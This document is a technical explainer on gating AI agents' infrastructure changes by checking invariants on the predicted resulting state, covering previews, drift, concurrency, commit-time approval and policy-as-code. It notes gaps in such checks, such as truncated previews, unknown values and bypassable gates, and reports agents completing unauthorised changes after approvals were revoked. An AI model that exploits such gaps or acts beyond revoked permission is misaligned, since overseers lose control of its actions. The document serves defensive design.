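# Checking an AI agent's proposed change against invariants on the resulting system state

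## The basic idea: judging the state a change leads to

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a task, requests an action, reads the result and requests the next action. The actions run through tools, such as a command line, a database connection or a cloud provider's programming interface, and they change systems that other people rely on. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that mistakenly starts deleting a production job and that job's databases and telemetry. Stopping the agent does not restore what it has deleted, and nobody can return a whole distributed system to an earlier checkpoint while other services are using it.

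This is why some checks run before a change takes effect. Many of them are per-action checks, which allow or refuse an action based on the action itself. *ToolSafe* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which a guard model takes the candidate action, the session history, the user's request and the tool descriptions, and returns a safety label. The formula has no term for the resulting system state.

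That omission matters when the harm comes from a combination of changes. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a system with a budget of $100,000 and two agents. One may spend $45,000 or nothing, and the other may spend $60,000 or nothing. Each purchase is within the rules, and each agent sees only its own part of the accounts, but if both spend, they exceed the budget by $5,000. A checker can find the problem only by calculating the total after the purchase and comparing it with the budget.

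The same approach works for any rule about a system's state. A checker computes the state the system would be in after the proposed change (the resulting state) and refuses the change if that state breaks the rule.

### Terms from cloud computing

Most practical work on this idea concerns cloud accounts, in which an organisation rents storage, machines and networks and configures them through software. The terms below come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), but other providers have close equivalents.

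A resource is any object in a cloud service, such as a virtual machine, a database, a user account or a storage bucket, which holds files. A principal is a user, service or role that can make requests. A role, according to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, is an identity with specific permissions that provides temporary credentials to the person or program using it. An access policy is a document stating who may do what to which resource under which conditions. AWS's *How IAM works* explains that IAM denies every request unless a policy allows it, and that an explicit denial in any policy overrides all permissions elsewhere. Whether a person can read a file may therefore depend on several policies.

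Infrastructure-as-code means describing the wanted resources in text files and letting a tool make the cloud account match them. In a template for AWS's CloudFormation, one such tool, a bucket's public-access switches are four lines, each true or false. An agent that works this way proposes a change by editing a file, so a checker can examine the text before the change reaches the live system.

### The decision rule and its proof

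The check needs five pieces of notation.

- s is the state of the system: its configuration and data at one moment, as far as the checker represents them.
- a is a proposed change.
- T(s, a) is the transition, the state that results from making change a in state s.
- I(s) is the invariant, a condition that every permitted state of the system must satisfy.
- D(s, s′) is a before-and-after rule, a condition on the pair of current and resulting state, such as "no one gains access they lacked".

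A checker can judge only the features of a state that the checker represents. For example, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a monitoring system for agents, reduces each state to a row of yes/no answers to questions that domain experts have chosen. It treats two situations with the same answers as the same state, however much they differ otherwise.

Each change must pass through a gate, a component outside the agent. The gate admits a change a only if I(T(s, a)) holds. If there is a before-and-after rule, D(s, T(s, a)) must also hold.

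Testing one change at a time is enough to protect a sequence of any length. The computer scientist Robert Floyd formulated this argument in 1967 as a way of proving programs correct. MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) explains that if a property is true in the start state and every transition preserves it, it is true in all reachable states. The textbook's example is a robot that starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves only diagonally. Each move changes the sum of its coordinates by −2, 0 or 2, so the sum stays even. This proves that the robot can never reach (1, 0), without examining any of its possible routes.

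In the base case of the induction for a gate, we assume that I(s₀) holds, where s₀ is the starting state. For the inductive step, suppose that I(sₙ) holds after n proposals and someone proposes a change a.

- If I(T(sₙ, a)) is true, the gate admits the change. The new state sₙ₊₁ is T(sₙ, a), and I holds there because the gate has just tested it.
- If I(T(sₙ, a)) is false, the gate refuses. The system stays where it was, sₙ₊₁ equals sₙ, and I holds by assumption.

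In both cases I(sₙ₊₁) holds, and so I holds after any number of proposals.

A programmer who uses Floyd's principle has to prove that the program's own transitions preserve the property. A gate requires no proof about the agent, because it blocks any transition that would break I. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on who proposes a change, why they propose it or where it comes in the sequence. Sterling proves a theorem of this type for an architecture in which agents only propose changes and one component with a view of the whole state decides on them. The invariants hold in every reachable state even when the proposals come from hallucination, a faulty tool, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent reads) or a deliberate attack. Order does affect which proposals fail. For example, the gate would admit whichever of the two purchases above came first.

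The theorem guarantees safety but not usefulness, since a gate that blocks every change also satisfies it. It also assumes that the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, and many live systems do not. If one forgotten bucket already violates the invariant, a strict gate blocks every change that does not fix that bucket, including unrelated ones. A practical alternative is to compare the states before and after a change and block the change only if it adds a violation. Existing violations can then be fixed later.

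### A worked example with three settings

Take the invariant "no customer data is publicly readable" and a bucket that holds customer data. In Amazon's storage service, S3, the policy on a bucket can grant access to everyone. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* describes a setting, RestrictPublicBuckets, that overrides such a grant and limits access to Amazon's own services and authorised users of the owner's account. Administrators can apply it to the single bucket or to the whole account, and where the two differ S3 enforces the more restrictive one. Leaving aside organisation-wide settings and some other ways of granting access, the bucket is public only when three things are true together:

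- the account-level block is off
- the bucket-level block is off
- the bucket's policy is open to everyone.

We can treat each of these as a switch that is "on" in its permissive position. The three switches have eight combinations, and exactly one is bad.

A per-action rule on one switch might forbid attaching a public policy. The other two switches can be set in four combinations. In three of them, at least one block is still active, so attaching the policy exposes nothing. In the fourth, it publishes the data. The rule refuses the action in all four cases, and without the rule the action goes through in all four. A rule based only on the action's text cannot distinguish these cases because the text is the same each time.

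The rule also fails outright if someone attached a public policy years ago and a block has kept it from taking effect. AWS warns that removing the block makes such a bucket public again. The request that removes the block then exposes the data, and it can cover the whole account and need not name the bucket. S3's own BlockPublicPolicy setting, which the example assumes is off, is a per-action check with the same gap. It rejects any call that would attach a public policy but leaves existing policies as they are.

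An agent can turn on the three switches in six different orders. With the state check, the gate admits the first two steps in every order because the resulting states satisfy the invariant. It rejects the last step because that step leads to the bad state, whether it adds the public policy or removes one of the blocks.

Counting each switch in each position of the other two gives twelve possible steps, on which the rules compare as follows.

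| Rule | Steps refused | Harmless steps among them | Can the data become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all three switches | 0 of 12 | 0 | Yes |
| Never attach a public policy | 4 of 12 | 3 | Yes, if such a policy is already in place |
| Never turn on any of the three | 12 of 12 | 9 | No |
| Check the resulting state | 3 of 12 | 0 | No |

The per-action rule would also work if it included the missing conditions and refused a public policy only when both blocks are off, but the state check would then have to be written once for each switch. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) builds gates this way for an airline booking agent. Before a call changes the database, the gate reads the relevant records and tests, for example, whether the reservation is eligible for cancellation. This approach is manageable with a handful of tools but laborious when many actions lead to the same state, and AWS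 counts more than 40 actions for a user account alone. An invariant on the state needs to be written only once, and it covers actions that nobody thought of, provided the checker can compute their effects.

As with storage, several conditions must hold together before a virtual machine in a private network can exchange traffic with the internet. According to AWS's *Enable internet access for a VPC using an internet gateway*, even a machine with a public address cannot communicate with the internet unless its part of the network has a route to the gateway. AWS's *Add internet access to a subnet* adds that the machine's security group, a kind of firewall, must allow the traffic. In general, if n on/off settings are harmful only when all are on, just one of the 2ⁿ possible states is bad. Banning any one of the settings rules out 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, all but one of them harmless.

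The cruder rule, a ban on lifting blocks, still has the advantage of preserving a safety margin. After the gate admits two steps, the bucket is one step from exposure, and only the gate prevents that last step. AWS recommends turning on all its blocking settings for the account and again for each bucket, although one effective layer would keep the public out. Operators who want this margin can also write it into the invariant, for instance by requiring that at least two of the three switches stay off. Four of the eight states are then bad, so the gate refuses more changes.

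### Why some rules need two states

Some buckets are public on purpose because they serve a website, so checking the invariant in the example requires a record of which buckets hold customer data. Suppose engineers mark those buckets with a label. An agent could remove the label and then make the bucket public, and both resulting states would pass the check even though the bucket still holds customer data.

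The security researcher John McLean raised this type of objection against the Bell-LaPadula model, at the time the most widely accepted basis for verifying secure computer systems. In that model, a state is secure if, roughly, nobody can access material above their clearance or pass information down to a lower level. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, describes a "System Z" that responds to any access request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest level and granting the request. Every state of this system meets the model's definition of secure, yet everyone can access everything. McLean concluded that no definition based on secure states alone can be adequate and that the transitions need their own standard.

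Bell and LaPadula supported their model with a theorem that rests on the same induction as the gate's. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula*, McLean showed that the theorem can be proved for models that are obviously not secure, because the induction works for any condition substituted for I, sensible or not.

Before-and-after rules close part of this gap. "No change removes the customer-data label" stops the trick with the bucket, and "no one gains access they lacked" would stop System Z at its first step. But a before-and-after rule protects a whole sequence of changes only if D(s, s′) and D(s′, s″) together imply D(s, s″). The access rule meets this condition, because if nobody gains access in either of two steps, nobody has gained access over both. The rule "no change creates more than one new administrator" does not, because twenty permitted changes can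 create twenty administrators. Where a rule fails the condition, the limit belongs in an invariant on the total.

### When the check can run

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and distinguishes three moments for verification. Fifteen studies check the full sequence of actions before any of them runs, eight check each action just before it runs, and six examine the record after the task has ended. The other nine have no defined moment for verification.

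Checking the full sequence in advance makes it possible to refuse it before anything irreversible happens. However, most of the fifteen studies need a finite workflow laid out beforehand, and an agent that picks each step after reading the result of the last one has no such sequence to submit. The designer must also decide whether to check intermediate states. A check on the final state alone would admit a sequence that opens the bucket, copies the data out and closes it again. But some harmless sequences would be refused if every intermediate state were checked, such as one that deletes an old firewall rule a moment before adding its replacement.

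Checking each action before it runs, as in the induction above, suits agents that improvise. But the gate cannot test actions that the model has not generated yet, so an agent may complete nine steps of a database migration before the gate blocks the tenth, leaving the database in a permitted but useless state. To anticipate some violations, Wang and colleagues use a monitor that learns from past runs how often one kind of state follows another. It raises an alert when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In driving scenarios, the warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that produced no false alarms. These warnings are forecasts and don't provide the kind of guarantee that the induction does.

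A check that runs after the task has the complete record, but it cannot prevent damage and may also miss it. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, points out that a test passes if it does not cover the corrupted part, and that people cannot audit every action of a fast agent. In Althoubi's experiments with code edits that name their target by line number, a shift of one line corrupted 99.1% of files without any error message. A check before the change may wrongly refuse it, but that does less harm, because the agent receives a signal and can try another way.

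### Three conditions for the guarantee

First, the predicted state has to be right. The gate tests only a prediction of T(s, a), made with a preview, a simulation or a copy of the system. If the checker's record of the current settings is out of date, or a service fills in a default value that the checker does not model, the real system ends up in a different state from the one the gate approved.

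Second, the invariant must be correct. Sterling places this outside the theorem, because the system enforces a badly specified invariant just as strictly as a good one. Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish the invariants an administrator has in mind from the approximation a checker enforces, and claim only the weaker property for the approximation. With a reasonable checker, they expect limited damage, such as one wrong row in a table, but they accept that a wide gap between the two could let an agent delete all of production. Some harms also do not appear in any single state. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), for example, an agent reads customer emails for a good reason before sharing a summary with the team.

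Third, every change has to go through the gate. Althoubi assumes that the executor does not bypass the verifier. But engineers, scheduled jobs and other services also change the system, often directly. In that situation, Balakrishnan and colleagues promise only that the agent never takes the system from a safe state to an unsafe one, though others still may.

Even the reduced promise can fail if the state changes between the check and the write. Suppose a stored number must never fall below zero and is currently 1. The checker reads the 1 and approves subtracting 1, but another program subtracts 1 first, and the result is −1. Balakrishnan and colleagues would instead have the checker test whether the action itself locks the number and makes its write conditional on the value. Two agents' proposals can conflict in the same way if the gate tests both against the same old state, so it has to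 decide on them one after the other.

Time alone can also break an invariant. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot may turn on the stove and may leave the room. Ten minutes later the state violates the rule, although nobody has proposed a change that a gate could have refused. Such a rule needs both the gate and a monitor that runs on a clock.

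## Computing the resulting state before acting

To predict T(s, a), the state after a proposed change, a checker needs a starting state and a way to work out the change's effect on it. Some tools that make changes can also preview them. If a tool has no preview, the checker can run the change on a copy of the system or apply written rules that describe each action's effects.

### Previews from the tools that make the changes

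Terraform, HashiCorp's infrastructure-as-code tool, compares the edited configuration files with its record of the resources it manages and produces a plan, a machine-readable preview of the changes it is about to make. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the plan lists each resource's values before and after the change. It also gives the planned outcome in the same format as the current state, so a checker can run the same rule on both.

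A plan covers only what Terraform manages. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, point out that Terraform detects a manual edit to a virtual machine it manages but does not discover a new subnet that someone created in the web console. A plan may also leave out later changes. If its "complete" field is false, at least one more round of planning and applying is expected, and a checker that approves the plan has approved only the first round.

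Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, offers a server-side dry run. The client sends the request it plans to make, with an extra parameter. The server merges the request with the existing object, fills in defaults, runs its validation steps and returns the object it would have stored. The returned object therefore includes defaults that a reader of the request would miss. According to the Kubernetes documentation, some generated values, such as unique identifiers and assigned network ports, will probably differ when the client sends the real request.

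The dry run computes the object that would be stored, but not the effects of storing it. Normally, separate programs called controllers react to stored objects, for example by starting containers. According to Knative, a project that builds on Kubernetes, controllers do not act during a dry run, no containers start, and the server contacts no external systems. Each request that creates or edits something also covers only one object. If a change takes three requests, the server tests the second without the effects of the first, because the first dry run stored nothing, so the checker has to work out the combined result itself.

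Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has a preview tool called what-if that takes a deployment template and lists resources with the type of change each would undergo. Templates can contain other templates, and what-if stops expanding them after 500 nested templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes. It labels the remaining resources "Ignore", so a checker that treats "Ignore" as "no change" would pass resources that what-if has not evaluated. Azure Verified Modules, a library of ready-made templates, lists a known issue in which what-if also stops short when a nested template uses a function that Azure can evaluate only at run time.

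Kubernetes and Azure both require the same permissions for a preview as for the real change. An agent with credentials for running previews can therefore skip the preview and make the change, so the gate should hold those credentials.

### Copies, emulators and effect rules

A gate can also run the agent's exact request on a copy of the system and inspect the resulting state, which includes effects that nobody thought to list. This takes little extra work with a database, because the gate can run the agent's statements inside a transaction, query the result, and then commit or roll back.

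Cloud accounts are harder to copy. Yang and colleagues write that there is no safe way to test a configuration change on live infrastructure. An emulator, which imitates the provider's services on a local machine, avoids the danger, but its results are right only where the imitation is accurate. A separate cloud account runs the provider's real services, but its data, usage limits and connections to outside systems will differ from production. Neither helps much with an action such as paying an invoice. If the copy really pays, the harm has happened; otherwise, the predicted state leaves out whatever the payment would have set off.

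Effect rules let the checker predict the resulting state without a copy of the system. For each action, someone writes down which parts of the state it changes and how, for example "this call sets the named window to the given percentage". The checker applies the rule to the last observed state to predict the new one. This is fast, but it misses any effect the rule's writer did not know about. If opening a window also switches off the heating in one model of car and the rule omits this, the prediction is wrong and nothing signals the error.

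### A check on drafted actions in a car

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) uses effect rules to check a voice assistant that controls a car's windows, climate and navigation. A language model drafts a reply with tool calls. Before anything reaches the simulated car, a harness compares the draft with the manufacturer's written policy and returns the draft to the model with any findings.

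At the start of a conversation, a language model translates the policy into rules. A rule that depends on the car's state has five parts: a tool that reads the relevant values, the names of those values, a comparison, a threshold and the action the policy requires. For example, one policy tells the assistant to close all windows more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The rule for this policy reads the window positions, tests whether each exceeds 20 and names the call that closes the window. If the arguments of the required action do not fit the real tool, the harness treats the rule only as advice.

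For each draft, the harness estimates the resulting state as follows.

1. It takes the latest reading from the relevant observation tool.
2. It applies, in order, every action since that reading and every action in the draft.
3. Where a rule predicts an action's effect, it sets the variable to the action's argument. Where no rule does, or the action failed, it marks the affected variables as unknown.
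4. It evaluates the policy rules on the result and lists the actions that are still missing.

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's 100%, and the rear windows 0% and 10%. The draft only turns on the air conditioning. Two windows are more than 20% open, so the harness returns two ready-made calls that close them. Once the model adds these calls, both windows are closed in the projected state and the draft passes.

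Suppose the draft opens all the windows to 50% and turns on the air conditioning. In the projection every window is at 50%, so the harness requires the assistant to close all four. A check against the current positions would have flagged only two windows, because the draft creates the other two violations.

A list of missing actions can overlook a problem in the final state. The harness drops a required action from its list if the agent has already taken it or included it in the draft. Under the published formula, a draft could close the driver's window, reopen it to 50% and turn on the air conditioning, and the harness would report no finding for that window because the draft includes the required closing call. The harness is also more lenient than a strict gate. A check that crashes produces no finding, and when the permitted rounds of revision run out, the model gets one last correction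 that goes out without another check.

Bouchekir and colleagues report official results on 30 hidden tasks from a benchmark called CAR-bench, with three tries per task and Claude Opus 4.8 as the drafting model.

| Measure | With the harness | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once in three tries | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks solved in all three tries | 53.3% | 50.0% |
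| Tokens (units of text processed) per try | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Time per turn | 19.2 s | 3.2 s |

The gain on the strictest measure is one task out of 30. The scores also cover the whole harness, including 25 other checks and a second language model that reviews doubtful findings, so they don't show how much the projected state contributed. Single-try success ranged from 50% on ambiguous requests to 90% on tasks that test whether the assistant admits it lacks a capability. Code can check whether the assistant asked the driver a question, but not whether the question was necessary.

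### Values that exist only after the change

A cloud provider chooses some values, such as a new server's identifier, only when it creates the resource. Terraform prints "known after apply" in their place. In the machine-readable plan, the section on planned values leaves them out, so an unknown value looks the same as an unset one. A separate field, after_unknown, records which values are unknown.

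A user reported this problem in *JSON plan output data missing?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum. The printed plan listed nine settings of a disk as "known after apply", including whether the disk is encrypted. The machine-readable plan omitted all nine and only marked the whole block as unknown. A rule that searches this plan for disks with encryption set to false finds none, so the plan passes. A rule that requires encryption to be set to true rejects the plan, even if the disk would have been encrypted.

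Even a small update can have many unknown values. In another thread, *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, a plan that changes a single resource lists its disk size and zone name as known only after the change is applied.

A checker therefore needs to be able to return true, false or unknown. Terraform's built-in checks have a status for unknown, alongside pass, fail and error. The usual rules for combining the three values come from the logician Stephen Kleene. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and unknown otherwise. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and unknown otherwise.

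Suppose the checker in the storage example has no value for the bucket-level block setting. If the account-level block is on, one of the three conditions for a public bucket is false, so the bucket is private either way. If the account-level block is off and the policy is open, the result is unknown.

Kleene's rules sometimes return unknown when the answer is certain. For example, "the block is on or the block is off" evaluates to unknown if the setting is missing. A checker can avoid this by trying every possible combination of values for the missing settings and passing the change only if the invariant holds each time, but k missing on/off settings can require 2ᵏ trials.

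The designer still has to decide what the gate does when a check returns "unknown". Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, measured the errors from each choice in a simulation of 200 projects with purchasing budgets. The simulation made 40,000 checks, and 11,161 of the proposed purchases were valid. Partway through, the rules began to depend on facts that the checker did not read, such as special approval for hazardous materials. A checker that kept the old rules accepted 3,961 invalid purchases. One that applied the new rules and refused whatever it could not confirm accepted none of these, but it also blocked 2,618 of the valid purchases, almost a quarter.

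Reading more of the state avoided both errors. After each rule change, Heng's best checker identified which facts it needed, and it used 28% of the resources required to read everything. In 50 projects, a final rule depended on a purchasing freeze that no field recorded, so the checker could only report that it could not determine the answer.

Althoubi tested a more lenient policy on shell commands. A checker looked up each command's options in the tool's help text and refused the command if it did not find them all. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly refused 10.0% of valid ones, always because it had failed to extract a real option from the help text. When it let one ambiguous group of options through, wrongful refusals fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many invalid commands. But the test set contained no invalid commands in that group, so the experiment could not measure how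 many the lenient policy would let through.

For an invariant that protects against irreversible harm, refusing the change is the safer default when a value is unknown, and the agent can often set or find that value itself. It can set encryption explicitly in the configuration, or create a server with no network access, read its address, and then propose the firewall rule. The in-car harness similarly holds back the air-conditioning call until the assistant has read the window positions.

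### When the live system differs from the record

Drift is a difference between the recorded configuration and the live system. Staff at a major cloud provider told Yang and colleagues that it arises when engineers bypass the configuration files to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings or turn on logging while debugging, and nobody copies the changes back into the files.

Some previews miss changes made directly to the live system. CloudFormation's preview, called a change set, normally compares the new template with the last one deployed. If an engineer closed a firewall port by hand during an attack, the preview omits that change, and a deployment may reopen the port. AWS (2025) has introduced a drift-aware version that compares the new template, the old template and the live configuration.

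That still leaves resources that no template mentions. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which reads the provider's log of API calls, where changes from every tool are recorded, and uses a language model to write matching updates to the Terraform files. Across 372 drift scenarios, its first attempt was right 80% of the time, compared with 49% for an off-the-shelf Claude agent. This helps engineers keep their files current, but a record that is wrong one time in five is a poor basis for a gate. A checker would do better to use the log to identify which resources to reread.

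The tools that read the live system can also fail. In *RIVA*, Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues (2026) are concerned with tools that return wrong output without an error. When they made monitoring tools return empty text, a standard agent's success at detecting faults fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Their system must consult two different tools before it draws a conclusion. With one tool broken, it completed 50.0% of tasks on average, compared with 27.3% for the standard agent. These tasks are broader than reading one setting, but the same failure can affect a checker. If a broken inventory tool returns an empty list of public buckets, an unsafe account will look safe, so the checker should treat an unexpectedly empty result as unknown.

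### Rechecking at the moment of the write

An accurate reading also goes out of date while the agent works or waits for approval. In Heng's purchasing simulation, a checker that read the right fields but never refreshed their values accepted 5,244 invalid purchases and blocked 5,580 valid ones.

Databases handle this with optimistic concurrency control. Every stored item has a version number that goes up with each write, and the checker records the version of everything it used. At commit, when the change takes effect, the system compares those versions with the current ones and writes the change in a single atomic step, so no other change can happen between the comparison and the write. If any version has changed, the system rejects the write and the checker starts again from the new state. Heng proves that if each proposal records everything it depended on, the outcome is the same as if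 the changes had run one at a time. The gate's guarantee for sequences holds again, because each change is applied to the same state the gate tested it on.

Kubernetes keeps a version for each object and returns a conflict error if a client tries to replace an object using an old version. This version check protects only the object that the client is writing. Suppose the account-level block is off, the bucket-level block is on and the bucket's policy is closed. One agent opens the policy while another removes the bucket-level block. Either change alone is safe, but together they publish the data. If the system stores the two settings separately, the version check allows both changes because each agent finds the version of its own setting unchanged. The check has to include every setting that the invariant depends on.

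Quoting the text to be replaced gives a file edit a built-in version check. If that text has changed, the edit fails with an error. In Althoubi's tests, edits with exact quotations never landed in the wrong place when the tool rejected edits whose quoted text appeared more than once. When the tool used the first match instead, 2.0% of these edits landed in the wrong place.

It is hard to record everything an AI agent's proposal depended on. An ordinary program's reads are visible in its code, but a model's choice may depend on anything in its context. Heng gives the example of an agent placing an order based on a price quote it read five turns earlier. The call that places the order does not have to mention the quote.

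Heng tested this on a customer-service benchmark by changing a figure at the phone company after the agent had read it. A check of the current state let the agent act on the old figure in all 10 runs, while a check that also covered the agent's earlier reads prevented this in all 10. The benchmark's grader gave full marks to the runs in which the agent acted on the old figure. Heng introduced the changes deliberately, so the results do not show how often the problem arises in practice.

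All the stale writes satisfied the rules on the current state, so for an invariant such as "no customer data is publicly readable", rechecking the current state at commit is enough, whatever the agent read earlier. The longer record matters when a rule concerns the basis for the action, such as a rule that an order must match the latest quote. Recording the agent's whole context is cautious, but it causes needless refusals because much of what an agent reads is irrelevant to the action. If the system records less, someone has to decide in advance which reads matter.

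Approvals can go out of date too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a deployment with the owner's approval, which the owner then revokes. The files and the target have not changed, so a version check on them passes and the deployment goes ahead without permission. The paper proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a complete justification for the exact action at the moment of the write. The approval must still be in force, the facts behind it must be current, any prerequisites must be finished, the request must match what the owner approved, and the route it arrives by must still be allowed.

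These parts must all belong to the same approval. Suppose an owner approved a change to version 7 of a ticket, and that approval is still live. The ticket has since moved to version 8, and the owner approved a change to that version but then revoked the approval. A checker that looks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8.

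An early check can catch mistakes, but the component that writes the change has to repeat the check and make the write in one atomic step. If the approvals are stored in a different service, that service can issue a single-use reservation with an expiry time, which the write uses up. If an owner revokes the approval after the reservation is issued, the revocation may not take effect until the reservation expires, so a short gap remains.

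Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes on their own. The prompt stated that a change was allowed only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 36 runs per model, something relevant changed partway through. Without any signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 and Gemma 4 31B in 34. Notifying the agents cut these counts to 1, 0 and 10. Giving them a status tool they could consult cut GPT-5.6 Sol's count to 2, but Sonnet's only to 22 and Gemma's to 32. A recheck inside the write does not depend on the agent noticing anything, and in timing tests it added less than a millisecond on average to operations of about 50 milliseconds.

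### When an action has several possible outcomes

If a checker can list every possible outcome of an action, it can require the invariant to hold in all of them. In settings such as driving, such a checker would block almost every action, because almost any action could conceivably have a bad outcome. ProbGuard, the monitor by Wang and colleagues that learns from past runs, instead estimates the probability of a bad outcome.

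It first counts transitions between abstract states. If state i occurred nᵢ times and state j followed it nᵢⱼ times, and i has kᵢ possible successors, the estimated probability is

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

The added 1 gives a possible step a nonzero probability even if it never occurred in the recorded runs. ProbGuard uses the plain frequencies for its driving models.

Let r(i) be the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state i. If i is unsafe, r(i) is 1; otherwise, it is the average of r over the next states, weighted by their probabilities: r(i) = Σⱼ P(j | i) r(j). ProbGuard compares the probability of staying safe, 1 − r(i), with its threshold.

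Wang and colleagues tested it on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

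The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe behaviour but also reduced the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. With a warning in its prompt instead, the agent completed far more tasks, but it could ignore the warning.

In simulated driving, the monitor raised no false alarms in safe runs at a threshold of 0.3. Its longest warning at that threshold, across seven scenarios, was 15.84 seconds, but in two scenarios it warned only 0.34 and 0.01 seconds ahead. At 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of safe runs. Warnings reached up to 38.66 seconds only at 0.7, where every safe run set off a false alarm.

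This is considerably weaker than a definite check. A threshold of 0.9 allows a 10% risk of violation, and ten independent runs at that level have about a 65% chance of at least one violation. The estimate is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per scenario or task, but their formal bound requires 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household robot. Even with that many runs, the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence.

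Unlike the gate's guarantee, ProbGuard's estimate also depends on the agent, because its probabilities describe behaviour in the recorded runs. An agent that uses a new model, or follows instructions planted by an attacker, may behave differently. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current abstract state, so it can miss a risk that builds up through earlier events if the chosen yes/no questions don't cover those events.

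### Why the agent's own forecast should not feed the check

Asking the agent what its change will do is simpler than computing the resulting state, but less reliable. A misunderstanding that leads the agent to propose a harmful change is likely to make its forecast wrong too, and instructions planted by an attacker can influence both the change and the forecast.

Models also fill gaps in their information with assumptions. Heng gave GPT-6 Sol a log of 60 events and asked for the current version of a shared setting. With the last event hidden, three answers were possible, and the model was right in 12 to 17 of 40 tasks, close to chance. Longer reasoning, a second reviewing agent and a majority vote did not help, because the information was missing. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact raised the score to 40 out of 40. In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 named the version from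 before the hidden event in 76 of 80 tasks, as though that event had changed nothing. A forecast that assumes nothing has changed will be wrong whenever someone else has just altered the system.

In Santos-Grueiro's design, the agent may point to the approvals it relies on, but trusted software fetches the facts from the services that own them. A gate can compute the resulting state in the same way, taking only the proposed change from the agent and everything else from the live system, the preview or the effect rules. The agent's forecast can still serve as an extra warning. If the agent expects to delete one file and the preview lists 400, the mismatch is a reason to stop even when no invariant fails.

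## Policy-as-code: running rules over a planned configuration

After predicting the resulting state, a checker has to test it against the invariants. With policy-as-code, engineers write the rules as programs, keep them under version control and run them automatically. A rule engine reads structured data, such as a Terraform plan, and returns a result. Based on that result, the gate allows the change, refuses it or refers it to a person.

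### How the main engines reach a decision

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source rule engine whose rules are written in Rego. Its tutorial *Terraform* uses a rule that scores how much a plan would change. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an auto-scaling group, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, adds 10 points and deleting one adds 100. The rule approves a plan if the plan scores below 30 and doesn't change identity and access settings. A plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while one that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails. A team could apply low-scoring plans automatically and send the rest to a reviewer.

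OPA only computes an answer, and other software acts on it. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service for running Terraform, expects each OPA query to return a list of violations. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, the policy passes if the list is empty.

HashiCorp also has its own engine, Sentinel. It runs after the plan and can read the plan, the recorded state, the configuration files and details of the run, as HashiCorp explains. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes three settings for what happens when a policy fails:

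- Advisory: the run continues with a warning.
- Soft mandatory: the run stops unless someone with the right permission overrides the failure.
- Hard mandatory: the run stops, and the only way round the policy is to remove it.

When a soft mandatory policy fails, a person should decide whether the run continues. In Terraform, any user with permission to manage policy overrides can let it continue, so an agent's account should not have that permission. Advisory is the default level, so a new policy blocks nothing until someone raises its level.

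Kyverno began as an engine for Kubernetes and, according to its *Introduction*, now also checks Terraform resources and other structured data. Its rules use YAML, the usual text format for Kubernetes configuration, and CEL, a small expression language. Kyverno can block a change that breaks a rule (Enforce) or let it through and report it (Audit).

### The deployment pipeline and the admission step

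These engines usually run in one of two places. The first is the deployment pipeline, the automated steps that carry an edited file to the live system. There the engine runs after Terraform makes the plan and before it applies the plan. The engine checks all the planned changes together but misses any change made outside the pipeline.

The second is admission control in Kubernetes. When a request to create, change or delete an object arrives, the server first checks who sent it and whether they have permission. Admission controllers then examine the request before the server stores anything. Kubernetes first runs the controllers that can modify the object and then those that can only accept or reject it, and a single rejection stops the request. These checks apply to engineers and agents who contact the server directly as well as to the pipeline. Requests to read data skip admission control,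 so it cannot stop an agent from reading a password.

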